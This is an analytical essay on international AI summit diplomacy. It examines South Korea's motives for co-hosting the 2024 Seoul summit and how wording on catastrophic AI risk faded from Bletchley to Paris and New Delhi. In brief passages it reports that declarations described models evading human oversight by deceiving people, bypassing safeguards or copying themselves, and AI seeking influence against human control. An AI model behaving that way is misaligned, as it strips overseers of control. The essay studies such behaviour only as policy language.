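British ministers continued to treat the summit series as their own project. In April 2024 the government put its director of AI policy and the prime minister's adviser on AI in charge of its preparations for Seoul. In that month's announcement, the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024), Donelan said South Korea's history of technological innovation made it "perfectly placed" to advance the discussion. When the summit ended, she said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI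 risks* that its agreements marked the start of "Phase Two of our AI Safety agenda".

Britain was also seeking closer relations with South Korea for other reasons. Three weeks after Bletchley, the two countries signed *The Downing Street Accord* (UK government, 2023), which covers defence, science, trade and energy security. Their ministers were due to sign deals on AI, semiconductors and space the same week. In announcing those deals, the UK government noted that the two countries were preparing to co-host "the next AI Safety Summit". South Korea was a democracy with a large technology industry, and it was about to become a closer partner anyway. It probably also helped that South Korea was in Asia and outside the G7, since summits held only in Britain and France would have looked like a European club, but British ministers did not give that as a reason.

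### From a video call to a two-day summit

By May 2024 the mini virtual summit had become the AI Seoul Summit, a two-day event in three parts. The times below come from The Asia Business Daily's preview, *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*.

| Part | When (Seoul time) | Who ran it | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' session, by video | 21 May, 8.30–10 pm | President Yoon and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak | The G7, Singapore and Australia; the UN, EU and OECD; company heads |
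| Ministers' session, in person | 22 May, 2.20–5.40 pm | South Korea's science ministry and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | More than 19 countries, including China; companies, academics and civil society |
| AI Global Forum, in person | 22 May, 9 am–6 pm | South Korea's foreign ministry | Officials, companies, academics and civil society |

As at Bletchley, the hosts left China out of the leaders' session but invited it to the ministers' session. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the governments that attended.

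The two sessions that Britain co-hosted lasted less than five hours in total. South Korea's own forum was scheduled for nine hours, at the same site as the ministers' session and, according to CSIS, with mostly the same people. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy national security adviser to Yoon, said at a briefing that the forum grew out of proposals Yoon had made in 2023 at the UN General Assembly and at a summit of Pacific Rim economies (*Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week*, Korea JoongAng Daily, via Daum). The arrangement also gave the president, the science ministry and the foreign ministry an event each, which may explain why two of the events overlapped.

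The event was still modest. CSIS found that attendance was lower than at Bletchley and press coverage slightly lower. The Asia Business Daily expected the summit to attract less attention because France was to host the next full meeting. It also reported that Mozilla's head of public policy was skipping Seoul to concentrate on Paris.

South Korean officials also presented the wider agenda as their country's contribution. Wang said that Bletchley had been about safety and that Seoul would add innovation and inclusivity, so that delegates could discuss the benefits of AI as well as its risks. Innovation meant research and economic growth, and inclusivity meant that people should benefit from AI wherever they live and whatever they earn.

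These themes were already familiar to Yoon's government. He had called for new digital norms in New York in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and again in Paris in June 2023. In September 2023 his government published a Digital Bill of Rights, a charter based on freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. The Seoul agenda also included safety and innovation, and its theme of inclusivity is close to solidarity. South Korea therefore seems likely to have supplied the additions to the agenda, although the British government endorsed them too.

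### Global Pivotal State and the habit of hosting

Yoon had promised a larger role in the world for South Korea before he took office. His campaign's foreign-policy advisers introduced the slogan "Global Pivotal State" in January 2022, and he used it in a *Foreign Affairs* article to describe a country that would advance freedom, peace and prosperity beyond the Korean peninsula. Brookings' *South Korea as a global pivotal state* finds three main elements in the policy: liberal values, greater strategic relevance through the American alliance and other partnerships, and global public goods, which include aid, peacekeeping and hosting international conferences.

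Yoon's campaign also used the slogan to portray the outgoing president, Moon Jae-in, as timid and preoccupied with North Korea. Yoon's first foreign minister, Park Jin, described the ambition more positively, saying that South Korea had been a "rule-taker" and was emerging as a "rule-maker".

Brookings considers the policy different only in degree from the "Global Korea" policy of Lee Myung-bak, president from 2008 to 2013. Under Lee, South Korea became the first country outside the G7 to host the G20, in 2010, and hosted the Nuclear Security Summit in 2012. It also won, for Songdo, the headquarters of the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries. Pacheco Pardo (2024) calls this long-standing practice "host diplomacy" and cites the 2021 UN Peacekeeping Ministerial as another example.

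Yoon continued it. He lobbied for the Expo, but on 28 November 2023 Riyadh won by 119 votes to Busan's 29. In March 2024 Seoul hosted the third Summit for Democracy, a series President Biden started. In September 2024 it co-hosted the second summit on responsible AI in the military domain with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the UK. The foreign and defence ministries organised the September summit and invited 2,000 participants from 90 countries, according to The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024).

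The subjects of these meetings have little in common, but South Korea usually took over a series that another government had begun. The United States started the Nuclear Security Summit and the Summit for Democracy, the Netherlands started the military AI summit, and the United Kingdom started the AI safety summit. Taking over a series is easier than starting one because the guests already know why they should attend. It also means that South Korea's choice of subject depends partly on which series other governments have started, so hosting a summit on AI safety is weak evidence that it cared especially about AI safety.

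### Did Britain simply ask?

If British choice and timing explain the decision, London would have set the date and format before Seoul had its own plans, and would have kept some control. Most of this matches the record. The six-month interval came from Bletchley, a British minister announced the host, and Britain co-chaired both official sessions. The word "agreed" in the press release also suggests that Britain asked and South Korea accepted, but a British press officer would probably have used the same word if Seoul had lobbied for the role.

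This explains why South Korea had the chance to host, but not why it agreed. Agreeing required little, because Britain had proposed a video call and would share the work. Almost any of the six motives would have been enough, even if officials felt it only mildly. The expansion of the event after November is better evidence of South Korea's motives, because it took money, staff and several ministers' time, and the British announcement didn't require it.

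### The American alliance

A government that hosted the summit to please Washington would probably have done so at Washington's request or to support an American initiative, and would have followed American preferences on the agenda and guest list. South Korea has hosted summits for this reason before. Pacheco Pardo argues that it hosted the Nuclear Security Summit to support an Obama initiative, and that Yoon hosted the Summit for Democracy hoping to show the value of the alliance beyond security.

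Britain started the AI summits, though South Korea's science ministry traced Bletchley to a summit between Britain and the United States in June 2023. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (Yoon, 2024), Yoon praised both countries for founding AI safety institutes and said South Korea planned one too, to serve as a "node" in a global network.

China's exclusion from the leaders' session does not show that South Korea was deferring to Washington, because China had also been excluded from the leaders' session at Bletchley. South Korea's call for a UN organisation, in which China would have had a seat, suggests that it was not. I know of no public statement that the United States asked South Korea to host.

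South Korea's alliance with the United States probably made the decision easier, but that does not mean it hosted the summit for Washington's sake. It could accept a British offer knowing that Washington supported the summit series, and it might have hesitated over a similar offer from Beijing.

### Standing

If South Korea co-hosted the summit to raise its standing, we would expect officials to talk about rank, make the event bigger and more distinctively their own, and seek similar events on unrelated subjects. The evidence supports all three. Wang said hosting showed that the world had recognised Yoon's digital initiatives and the strength of South Korean technology companies. Park Sang-ook, Yoon's senior secretary for science, expected the summit to help South Korea "increase its global influence as a leading AI country" and join an "AI G3", the top three countries in AI. At the forum,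 the foreign minister said the country was well placed to take on "unique roles and responsibilities" in AI governance (Cho (2024), in *Opening Remarks*).

Officials make such claims about most events, and they made many of these to South Korean reporters, so the claims may show only that the government thought voters would like them. The country's conduct is better evidence. If it had only wanted to do Britain a favour, it could have just chaired the video call. But it also added a day-long forum under its own foreign ministry, and the event's title gained the name of Seoul and dropped the word "safety".

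South Korea is not a G7 member, but co-hosting let Yoon co-chair a leaders' session made up of the G7 countries, Singapore, Australia and South Korea. Two months earlier, Pacheco Pardo wrote that South Korea was pushing to expand the G7, formally or informally, to include itself and Australia. Novotná (2025) disagrees in *Beyond the Pivot*, arguing that Seoul has become a near-regular G7 partner without formally seeking membership. On either account, South Korea valued taking part. However, the hosts inherited the guest list from Bletchley, so South Korea did not design the session to bring itself closer to the G7.

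South Korea agreed to co-host the summit four weeks before it lost the Expo vote, so the defeat cannot explain that decision. The government might have made more of the summit afterwards to compensate for the defeat, but the public statements contain no sign of this. The summit also took place six weeks after the parliamentary elections of 10 April 2024, too late to help Yoon's party in them. Pacheco Pardo thought that the Summit for Democracy might help the party by making Yoon look presidential.

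South Korea's decision to widen the agenda fits awkwardly with this explanation, because a state seeking standing had reason to stress catastrophic risk in 2024, while the great powers were taking it seriously. South Korea most likely chose differently because Britain had already made catastrophic risk its theme. Repeating the British message would have made Seoul a follow-up meeting, so adding two themes from Yoon's speeches gave the summit a South Korean character. Inclusivity also suited South Korea's role as a bridge between rich and developing countries, which it had played at the G20 in 2010.

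South Korea's wish to lead has outlasted Yoon. Prime Minister Kim Min-seok serves under Lee Jae-myung, Yoon's successor and political opponent. In March 2026, Kim said that winning UN agencies' backing for a global AI hub had made South Korea a country that leads the world order in AI, and that it had never before offered to lead a global agenda, according to OhmyNews' *김민석 총리 "세계 선도국가의 꿈, 글로벌 AI 허브 유치로 시작"*. The second claim overlooks the 2024 summit, which South Korea co-hosted.

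### Chips and AI companies

South Korean officials used the summit to display the country's companies, put its products on the agenda and argue for light regulation, as would be expected if it was partly trade promotion. Samsung and the internet company Naver attended both Bletchley and Seoul, alongside the large American developers. Lee had used Bletchley to promote low-power AI chips as a way to reduce AI's electricity consumption and carbon emissions, and The Asia Business Daily expected the ministers' session in Seoul to feature the same idea.

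The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* reports that the statement the ministers adopted included South Korea's vision for energy-efficient AI and semiconductors. This is a good example of what a chair can do. Lee could only recommend the chips as a guest at Bletchley, but six months later he co-chaired the meeting that approved the text.

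The addition of innovation to the agenda fits this explanation better than any other. Yoon told the leaders that AI needed "free and open research and development" and would provide a new source of growth for the world economy. South Korea's science ministry had argued for minimal regulation at Bletchley, so it would naturally want its own summit to discuss the possible drawbacks of regulation.

But Lee had already promoted chips at Bletchley, where Britain was the host. His ministry reported "significant interest and support" there, though South Korea's new role as the next host may have made others more willing to listen. The ministry's job includes helping the technology industry, so it would probably have promoted chips at any international meeting. Commercial interest therefore explains how South Korea used the summit better than it explains why South Korea wanted to host one.

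South Korea's commercial motives are also difficult to separate from its pursuit of standing. Joining an "AI G3" would mean both higher sales and a higher rank, and Park presented it as a single goal. The two motives differ mainly in audience, since a sales effort is aimed at customers and investors and a claim to leadership at other governments, but the programme had room for both.

### Momentum for a domestic AI law

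If the South Korean government wanted the summit to help pass an AI law, it would presumably have treated the summit as a deadline and told legislators that a host needed its own law. The draft AI Basic Law failed to pass before the summit, which the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada called a "sobering reminder" of how hard it is to turn principles into action.

Failure does not prove that the government never tried. But Yoon did not mention the bill in his opening remarks, although he mentioned the Digital Bill of Rights and the planned institute, and Wang and Park did not include the bill among their reasons for hosting. The National Assembly passed an AI law that December, and the summit may have helped by drawing attention to the subject, but that would be a consequence of hosting, not a reason for it. This explanation has the least support of the six.

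### Concern about severe risk

Officials who feared mass harm or loss of control would likely have said so in their speeches, kept the agenda close to those dangers, and accepted some cost to domestic industry. When Yoon spoke on 21 May, he gave two examples of risk, a deepening digital divide and fake news made with deepfakes. At the forum the next day, Cho mentioned misinformation, digital surveillance and the military use of AI. Neither man mentioned losing control of AI systems or AI help with weapons of mass destruction, so neither used catastrophic-risk language as defined earlier.

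Yoon does seem to have been consistently concerned about fake news. At the Summit for Democracy in March, he had already said that AI-made disinformation threatened democratic systems, as Ramage (2024) reports in *Korea's 2024 Summit for Democracy Takes Aim at AI*. He may have been sincerely worried about AI without being worried about catastrophe.

Some evidence supports the other side. South Korea had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions catastrophic harm. After Bletchley, Lee said his ministry would consider a framework for safety testing and a research institute. In a joint article with Sunak, published the day before the summit, Yoon promised to ask companies to show how they assess and respond to risk. The same day, a senior presidential official predicted "noticeable progress" in defining the risks and how to assess them (Nam, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on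 safety, innovation, inclusivity*).

Fear of severe harm could explain most of this, but so could other motives. Yoon could have signed the article because Britain wanted it, and supported the institute because other advanced democracies were founding their own. The summit's wider agenda also suggests, though not decisively, that severe risk was not the main motive. CSIS saw some merit in the criticism that the extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive. A host who cared deeply about catastrophe might still have accepted some dilution to keep developing countries interested. But believing this of South Korea would require some evidence that its officials resisted the change, and in public they took credit for the wider agenda.

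### What the internal papers could settle

I think Britain created the opportunity, and South Korea took it mainly because its government was already looking for ways to raise the country's standing. The science ministry then seems to have used the event to help the country's industry. Fear of severe risk may have played some part, but the public statements give little reason to think that South Korea would have declined without it.

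Any answer relies heavily on officials' public statements. In their announcements, neither government said who first suggested South Korea, whether Britain approached any other country, or whether either government consulted the United States. Who first suggested South Korea matters most. If South Korea lobbied for the role before 1 November, the case that it wanted international standing becomes much stronger. If Britain asked at the last minute because another country had declined, South Korea's decision to accept is very weak evidence of its motives.

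It would also help to know who decided to turn a video call into a summit in Seoul, and who proposed adding innovation and inclusivity. South Korean officials took credit for the broader agenda, but British officials may have wanted it too, perhaps to attract countries that found Bletchley too gloomy. Any drafts the two technology ministries exchanged would probably settle this.

The briefings that Yoon received on the dangers of AI would be the most useful evidence of what he believed. His silence about loss of control on 21 May would look like tact towards industry or his guests if the briefings discussed it at length. If they covered only deepfakes and the digital divide, he was saying what he thought. Historians may have to wait for these documents, since Britain normally transfers government files to its National Archives after 20 years, and South Korean law lets a president seal some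 records for up to 15 years.

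## How did the summits' wording on catastrophic risk change with the host?

The first four AI summits produced six main texts. Only two, the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 and the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, use catastrophic-risk language, defined here as naming loss of control or serious help with weapons of mass destruction. The texts from Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026 contain none.

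Each summit had a different chair, and each host may have written its own priorities into the text. But the Paris wording may also have changed because Donald Trump had returned to the White House three weeks earlier, and his administration disliked talk of AI safety. Separating the two explanations requires the drafts and the dates as well as the final wording.

### Six texts side by side

The Bletchley entries in the table come from the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and the Seoul entries come from the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which reproduces all three Seoul texts. The Paris wording comes from the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which member states received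 three days before the summit opened. The New Delhi wording and list of endorsers come from the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The shares in the last column are rough because many sentences cover both benefits and risks.

| Text | Signatories | Severe harm and loss of control | Thresholds and duties | Share about opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | "serious, even catastrophic, harm"; "unintended issues of control" | No thresholds; developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety | About a quarter |
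| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | Neither; a "broad range of risks" | Support for AI safety institutes | About a quarter |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, 21 May 2024 | The same 10 countries and the EU | Neither; "AI harms and safety incidents" | Cooperation on safety science, which "may include" sharing information about models | Almost none |
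| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | "severe risks"; help with "chemical or biological weapons"; models that "evade human oversight" | A plan to identify thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit | Over a third |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60, including China but not the US or UK | Neither; "risks of AI to information integrity" | None; "we note the voluntary commitments" from earlier summits | More than half |
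| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund, including the US, UK and China | Neither; "potential security aspects" | None; "industry-led voluntary measures" | Nearly all |

Some of these totals vary by source and date. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* reports 91 endorsers.

The Bletchley Declaration gives a stark warning but does not describe what a catastrophe would involve. Its signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to study the risks together and to build "risk-based policies" in their own countries, recognising that their approaches might differ.

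In Seoul, ministers dropped the word "catastrophic" and described the dangers much more precisely. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model that could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people, bypassing its safeguards or copying itself without permission. A simple search for alarming words would wrongly rank the Bletchley text above this one.

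The ministers also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without countermeasures, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. No other text in the series comes as close to setting a deadline for governments to act on catastrophic risk, though this was only a plan and an "ambition". The Paris statement does not mention thresholds.

The leaders, who met by video the day before, had agreed to a much milder text. Their declaration adopts South Korea's three-part agenda, calling safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", and mentions neither mass harm nor loss of control. The leaders also adopted a Statement of Intent on safety science, but it covers how institutes should cooperate and does not describe which risks should worry them. So the text that President Yoon approved himself contains less about severe risk than the one from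 the meeting his science minister co-chaired.

The Paris statement has one paragraph on trust and safety, of about 70 words. The final statement is 799 words long, according to Olson's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" (roughly, disinformation).

The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "harm", and it uses "voluntary" ten times in fewer than a thousand words. At Bletchley in 2023, governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of "potential risks" was "especially urgent". In similar wording at New Delhi in 2026, they noted that deepening their understanding of "potential security aspects" remained "important".

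### What each host wanted

Britain wanted other governments to state the danger explicitly. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported that a British draft dated 16 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, already contained the phrase "even catastrophic, harm". They describe the summit as part of Sunak's effort to put the UK at the forefront of AI and to influence how other countries regulated it. The UK government's first objectives for the summit included a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need for action. It published a discussion paper on those risks a week before the summit.

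Guests softened the British draft but kept its main point. The draft attributed possible catastrophe to the "most dangerous capabilities" of frontier models, which the final text changed to "most significant capabilities". The draft also described AI systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The final text replaced this explicit description of power-seeking with "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means that a system pursues what people want it to pursue.

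The draft shows that Britain wanted the warning, but not why. Sunak may have feared the technology, wanted Britain to look important by hosting a summit on a catastrophic danger, or both.

Britain still co-chaired both official sessions in Seoul, so it is hard to tell which country contributed which wording. South Korea probably added the language on innovation and inclusivity and the reference to low-power chips. The passages on weapons and on evading oversight seem more likely to have come from Britain. Neither Yoon nor his foreign minister raised those dangers in their speeches, and the British government presented the ministers' agreement at home as new work on severe risks.

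France's main aim was to attract money. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion over the next few years, and argues that the summit's format, which made consensus harder, helped France attract interest in its AI sector. Davies (2025), in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, reports that President Macron advertised the country's electricity supply to data-centre investors with the line "plug, baby, plug", and compares the event to a tech fair.

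The French organisers also took little interest in catastrophic risk. Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, had dismissed it as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for it, according to *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that participants had to present their work on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The organisers put discussion of Bengio's new International AI Safety Report in a back room.

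Some people thought a change of emphasis was overdue. Writing in *Expert Comment*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the shift away from the earlier summits' safety framing, but thought Paris had missed an opportunity. A host could sincerely believe that bias and job losses deserve more attention than a hypothetical catastrophe.

But if France had mainly wanted to focus on current harms, its statement should have been strong on them. It offers little beyond observatories to study energy use and employment and a platform for public-interest AI. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told Davies that it did not adequately address real-world harms. RUSI also found discussion of current harms muted. The investment drive better explains the neglect of both catastrophic risk and current harms than a preference for one over the other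 does. Still, Macron defended the need for AI rules at the summit, so France was not simply arguing against regulation.

India co-chaired the Paris summit and ran the next one alone. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes how the Indian government presented itself as "a key convenor" and widened the discussion from frontier risks to economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, notes that the summit was the first in the series to be held in the Global South and reports a $200 billion boost for the host.

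The declaration suits a government that wants to speak for developing countries. It opens with a Sanskrit maxim about the welfare of all and calls for cheaper access to AI resources, more training and the spread of applications that have worked elsewhere. Prime Minister Modi had already said in Paris that some people worried about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but that nobody except humans held "the key to our collective future". He expressed little alarm, though he added that people should be guided by a sense of responsibility.

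France and India both signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which warned of catastrophe or severe risk, but neither gave such a warning when it hosted its own summit. This is some of the better evidence that the host affects a summit's wording. It also suggests that a guest's signature is weak evidence of what its government believes.

### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris

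The United States did not say exactly why it refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Neither remark explains the refusal very well, because the statement imposed no regulation and had little to do with safety.

The rest of the wording was more likely the problem. Transformer published a draft dated 30 January and predicted that its emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability would put American officials off. The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'* (2025) mentions reports that the US had questioned the wording, which was said to include references to "sustainable and inclusive AI", words that were also in the statement's title.

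Britain's stated reason for not signing sounds almost like the opposite of the American one. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the British government agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with "harder questions around national security". A spokesperson said, "This isn't about the US." Five months later, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) gave the same explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. CSIS accepts that the two countries had very different reasons.

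Britain's explanation is plausible, since the country had built its AI diplomacy on safety, but it was also convenient. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the UK should strongly consider declining to sign if the US declined. Afterwards, a British AI trade body welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open opportunities to work closely with American partners.

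A year later Britain signed the New Delhi declaration, although its stated reasons for refusing the Paris statement also applied to this one. The New Delhi text contains less on both of the subjects Britain had complained about, governance and security. The Paris statement reaffirmed plans for a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel, while the New Delhi text refers only to "existing international and other initiatives". Its section on security endorses voluntary measures led by industry.

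One difference was that this time the United States signed. Britain may also have valued its relations with India, or come to expect less from these texts. But despite what its spokesperson said, Britain's two decisions make more sense if it did not want to take a different position from the United States.

### Host, Washington or evidence?

If hosts determine the wording, it should change when the host changes, even if American policy stays the same. If the wording depends on American policy, it should change with the US administration, whoever is hosting. And if governments are responding to evidence of danger, their warnings should become stronger or more specific as the evidence accumulates.

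| Summit | Chair | US president | Catastrophic-risk language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | UK | Biden | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | South Korea and UK | Biden | Yes, in the ministers' text |
| Paris, 2025 | France and India | Trump | No |
| New Delhi, 2026 | India | Trump | No |

Britain chaired or co-chaired all the summits that used catastrophic-risk language, and they all took place under Joe Biden. India chaired or co-chaired all the summits that did not, and they all took place under Trump. Because the two groups differ in both host and US president, the presence or absence of a warning cannot separate the host's influence from Washington's. Four summits would be a small sample even without this overlap.

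France had taken "safety" out of the summit's title while Biden was still president, more than five months before Trump won the election. The Seoul Declaration of 21 May 2024 already refers to "the upcoming AI Action Summit to be held in France". CSIS's analysis of the Seoul summit had also described a French plan in which safety was one of five topics. American policy under Trump cannot explain those choices.

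The Paris text was also finished before Vance addressed the summit on 11 February. The draft of 30 January differs very little from the version that EU governments received on 7 February. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that member states had completed their endorsement on the evening of 6 February.

This rules out his speech as a cause, but French officials had known since November who the next American president would be. Some of the drafting history suggests that they or their negotiating partners adjusted the text in response. *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* (Hersey, 2024) described a December draft that envisaged a new global forum on AI governance, with contributions from the network of AI safety institutes. *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) reported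 that an early draft also committed governments to "clear monitoring" of the voluntary commitments from previous summits. The final version only noted those commitments and left out the network's work.

France seems to have put its own priorities first and lost the American signature as a result. Someone evidently wanted less about safety in the text, and it might have been the Americans, but a host trying mainly to satisfy the Trump administration would hardly have kept "inclusive and sustainable" in the title.

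India's declaration never uses the words "inclusive" or "sustainable", although The Week lists social inclusion and sustainability among India's aims for the summit. It repeatedly refers to national sovereignty, national laws and voluntary frameworks. India kept the substance of its development agenda but left out the two words that had reportedly caused trouble with Washington a year earlier.

India plausibly left these words out to get the American signature. Any bargaining took place before 10 February 2026, because the revised draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is almost identical to the final text. An earlier Indian draft would show whether the words were ever included. India may also have avoided them on its own initiative, after seeing what happened to its co-chair.

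New evidence is the weakest explanation for the changes in wording. It fits the change from Bletchley to Seoul, since an interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out just before the Seoul summit and the ministers' warnings became more specific. After Seoul, however, the wording moved in the opposite direction from what this explanation predicts. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* points out that the Paris statement contained no substantial safety commitments even though the final version of the report had just appeared.

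After May 2024, governments stopped mentioning dangers they had just described in detail. Bouverot might reply that the evidence was weak and that France was right to discount it, but that would explain the change only if the evidence had become weaker after May 2024, and she did not claim that it had. The incidents with AI agents that came to light in July 2026 are too recent to have influenced any of the four texts.

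Who hosts a summit seems to best explain what its text includes, such as South Korea's chips, France's observatories or India's pillars of development. Washington's preferences probably explain more of what the host leaves out, at least when the host wants the American signature badly enough.

### The lowest common denominator

These changes in wording may not reveal much about the hosts. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies that when so many countries draft a text together, looking for "the smallest common denominator" often leads to a very weak statement. The number of signatories roughly doubled between Bletchley and Paris and grew by almost half again in New Delhi, so catastrophic-risk language may have disappeared because the newcomers would not accept it.

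Of the 27 countries behind the Seoul Ministerial Statement, all but Nigeria and Turkey also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, according to the Belgrade embassy's list. These 25 governments had accepted detailed language about loss of control 21 months earlier, though newcomers may have made agreement harder in New Delhi. The Bletchley group was also diverse, and its members, including the United States, China, India, Saudi Arabia and Kenya, all accepted the word "catastrophic". Of the governments that took part in both periods, the United States had most visibly changed its position.

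The need for every government to agree also sets only an upper limit on how strong a text can be. The host, as chair, can still propose something weaker, so it is important to know what it proposed before other governments objected.

Britain's leaked draft was stronger than the agreed text, so the declaration understates what the host wanted. France's draft of 30 January already lacked any warning about severe harm. That draft had probably been through some negotiation, but France did not need other governments' agreement when Bouverot called the risk science fiction, or when it chose the summit's title and decided which events got the main rooms.

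The objection is strongest for India, because the only known draft is a late one. The declaration alone does not show whether India would have included language on severe risk if Washington had been willing to sign it. Modi's remarks in Paris suggest that severe risk was not a priority.

South Korea's case is the reverse of the one Galissaire described. The Ministerial Statement is much more specific about catastrophe than anything Yoon or his foreign minister said at the summit. South Korea endorsed the wording and co-chaired the meeting that adopted it, but the statement is poor evidence that South Korea itself feared catastrophe. A summit's title, programme and opening speeches are better evidence of the host's own view, because other states cannot veto them.

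### What Switzerland has said about Geneva in 2027

Switzerland, the next host, has so far sounded more like France and India than like Britain. The Geneva summit is on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives it two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". Neither priority mentions mass harm or loss of control, and the word "use" suggests more concern with how AI is applied than with what a model can do.

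Switzerland has been unusually open about what it hopes to gain. In 2025 the Swiss Federal Council argued that hosting a summit would help the country shape the international debate while "reinforcing its position" as a centre of research and innovation. Albert Rösti, the minister who attended both the Bletchley and Paris summits, expressed Swiss interest in hosting while in Paris. He has since called Geneva "the natural home for this work" because so many international organisations are already there, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. The summit is expected to cost about CHF6 million, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*.

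The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, made a different argument in New Delhi. According to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*, he urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers would not control AI governance, and said that Geneva would focus on international law and commonly accepted global rules. Theories of small states would predict this. International law is not one of the two priorities the Swiss government announced six months later, though it may still fall under "trustworthy" use.

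The Geneva summit could help to separate explanations that the first four summits do not distinguish, because Trump will still be president when it takes place in June 2027. If the Swiss declaration names loss of control while his administration still opposes such language, American preferences cannot be decisive. If his administration has come to accept such language by then, a stronger declaration would be much less informative, and the early Swiss drafts would be more useful evidence than the final text.

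## How can an observer tell standing from belief?

A government's signature on a warning at another country's summit is weak evidence that it believes the warning, as the French and Indian summits showed. An observer who wants to know what a government believes has to find actions it would take if it believed the warning but avoid if it only wanted standing. The observer first has to define what it means for a state to believe something.

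### What it means for a state to believe something

A state has no mind, and the people who act for it disagree. President Yoon's speech in Seoul named much milder dangers than the statement from the meeting his science minister co-chaired the next day. A researcher at a safety institute may worry about loss of control while trade officials worry about chip exports. An observer has no general way to decide whose belief counts as South Korea's.

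Taking one decision at a time is more useful. For a given decision, a state believes in catastrophic risk to the extent that the officials who control the decision treat the risk as a reason for making it. On this definition, an expert's worry matters only if it reaches someone with a budget or the power to sign, and a president's private fear matters only if he acts on it. Belief also comes in degrees. A minister who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent might fund a testing laboratory but refuse to quarrel with Washington over the risk.

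This definition risks circularity, as does defining middle powers by their conduct. An observer who infers belief from a signature cannot then use the belief to explain the signature. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) allows that signatories may hold stronger or weaker beliefs about the risk, but assumes that they treat it as comparable to the risk of nuclear war in the 1960s, partly because states willing to negotiate limits would probably share that view. The assumption is reasonable for designing an agreement but not for studying motives, because a state might negotiate for standing or because an ally asked. An observer can avoid the circularity by inferring belief from some acts and checking it against others.

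Beliefs also change. Formal models of signalling usually give each state a fixed "type", a hidden characteristic that other states try to guess. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that real types shift because new people take over the decisions and individuals change their aims. A conclusion about Yoon's government in 2024 may not hold for his successor's in 2026.

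### Conviction, standing, imitation and pressure

A government could have at least four motives for signing a declaration on catastrophic AI risk or founding an AI safety institute. These motives differ in when the government would act and in what would make it stop.

| Motive | When the government acts | What would make it stop |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | When it thinks that acting will reduce the danger | Evidence that the danger is small or that acting is useless |
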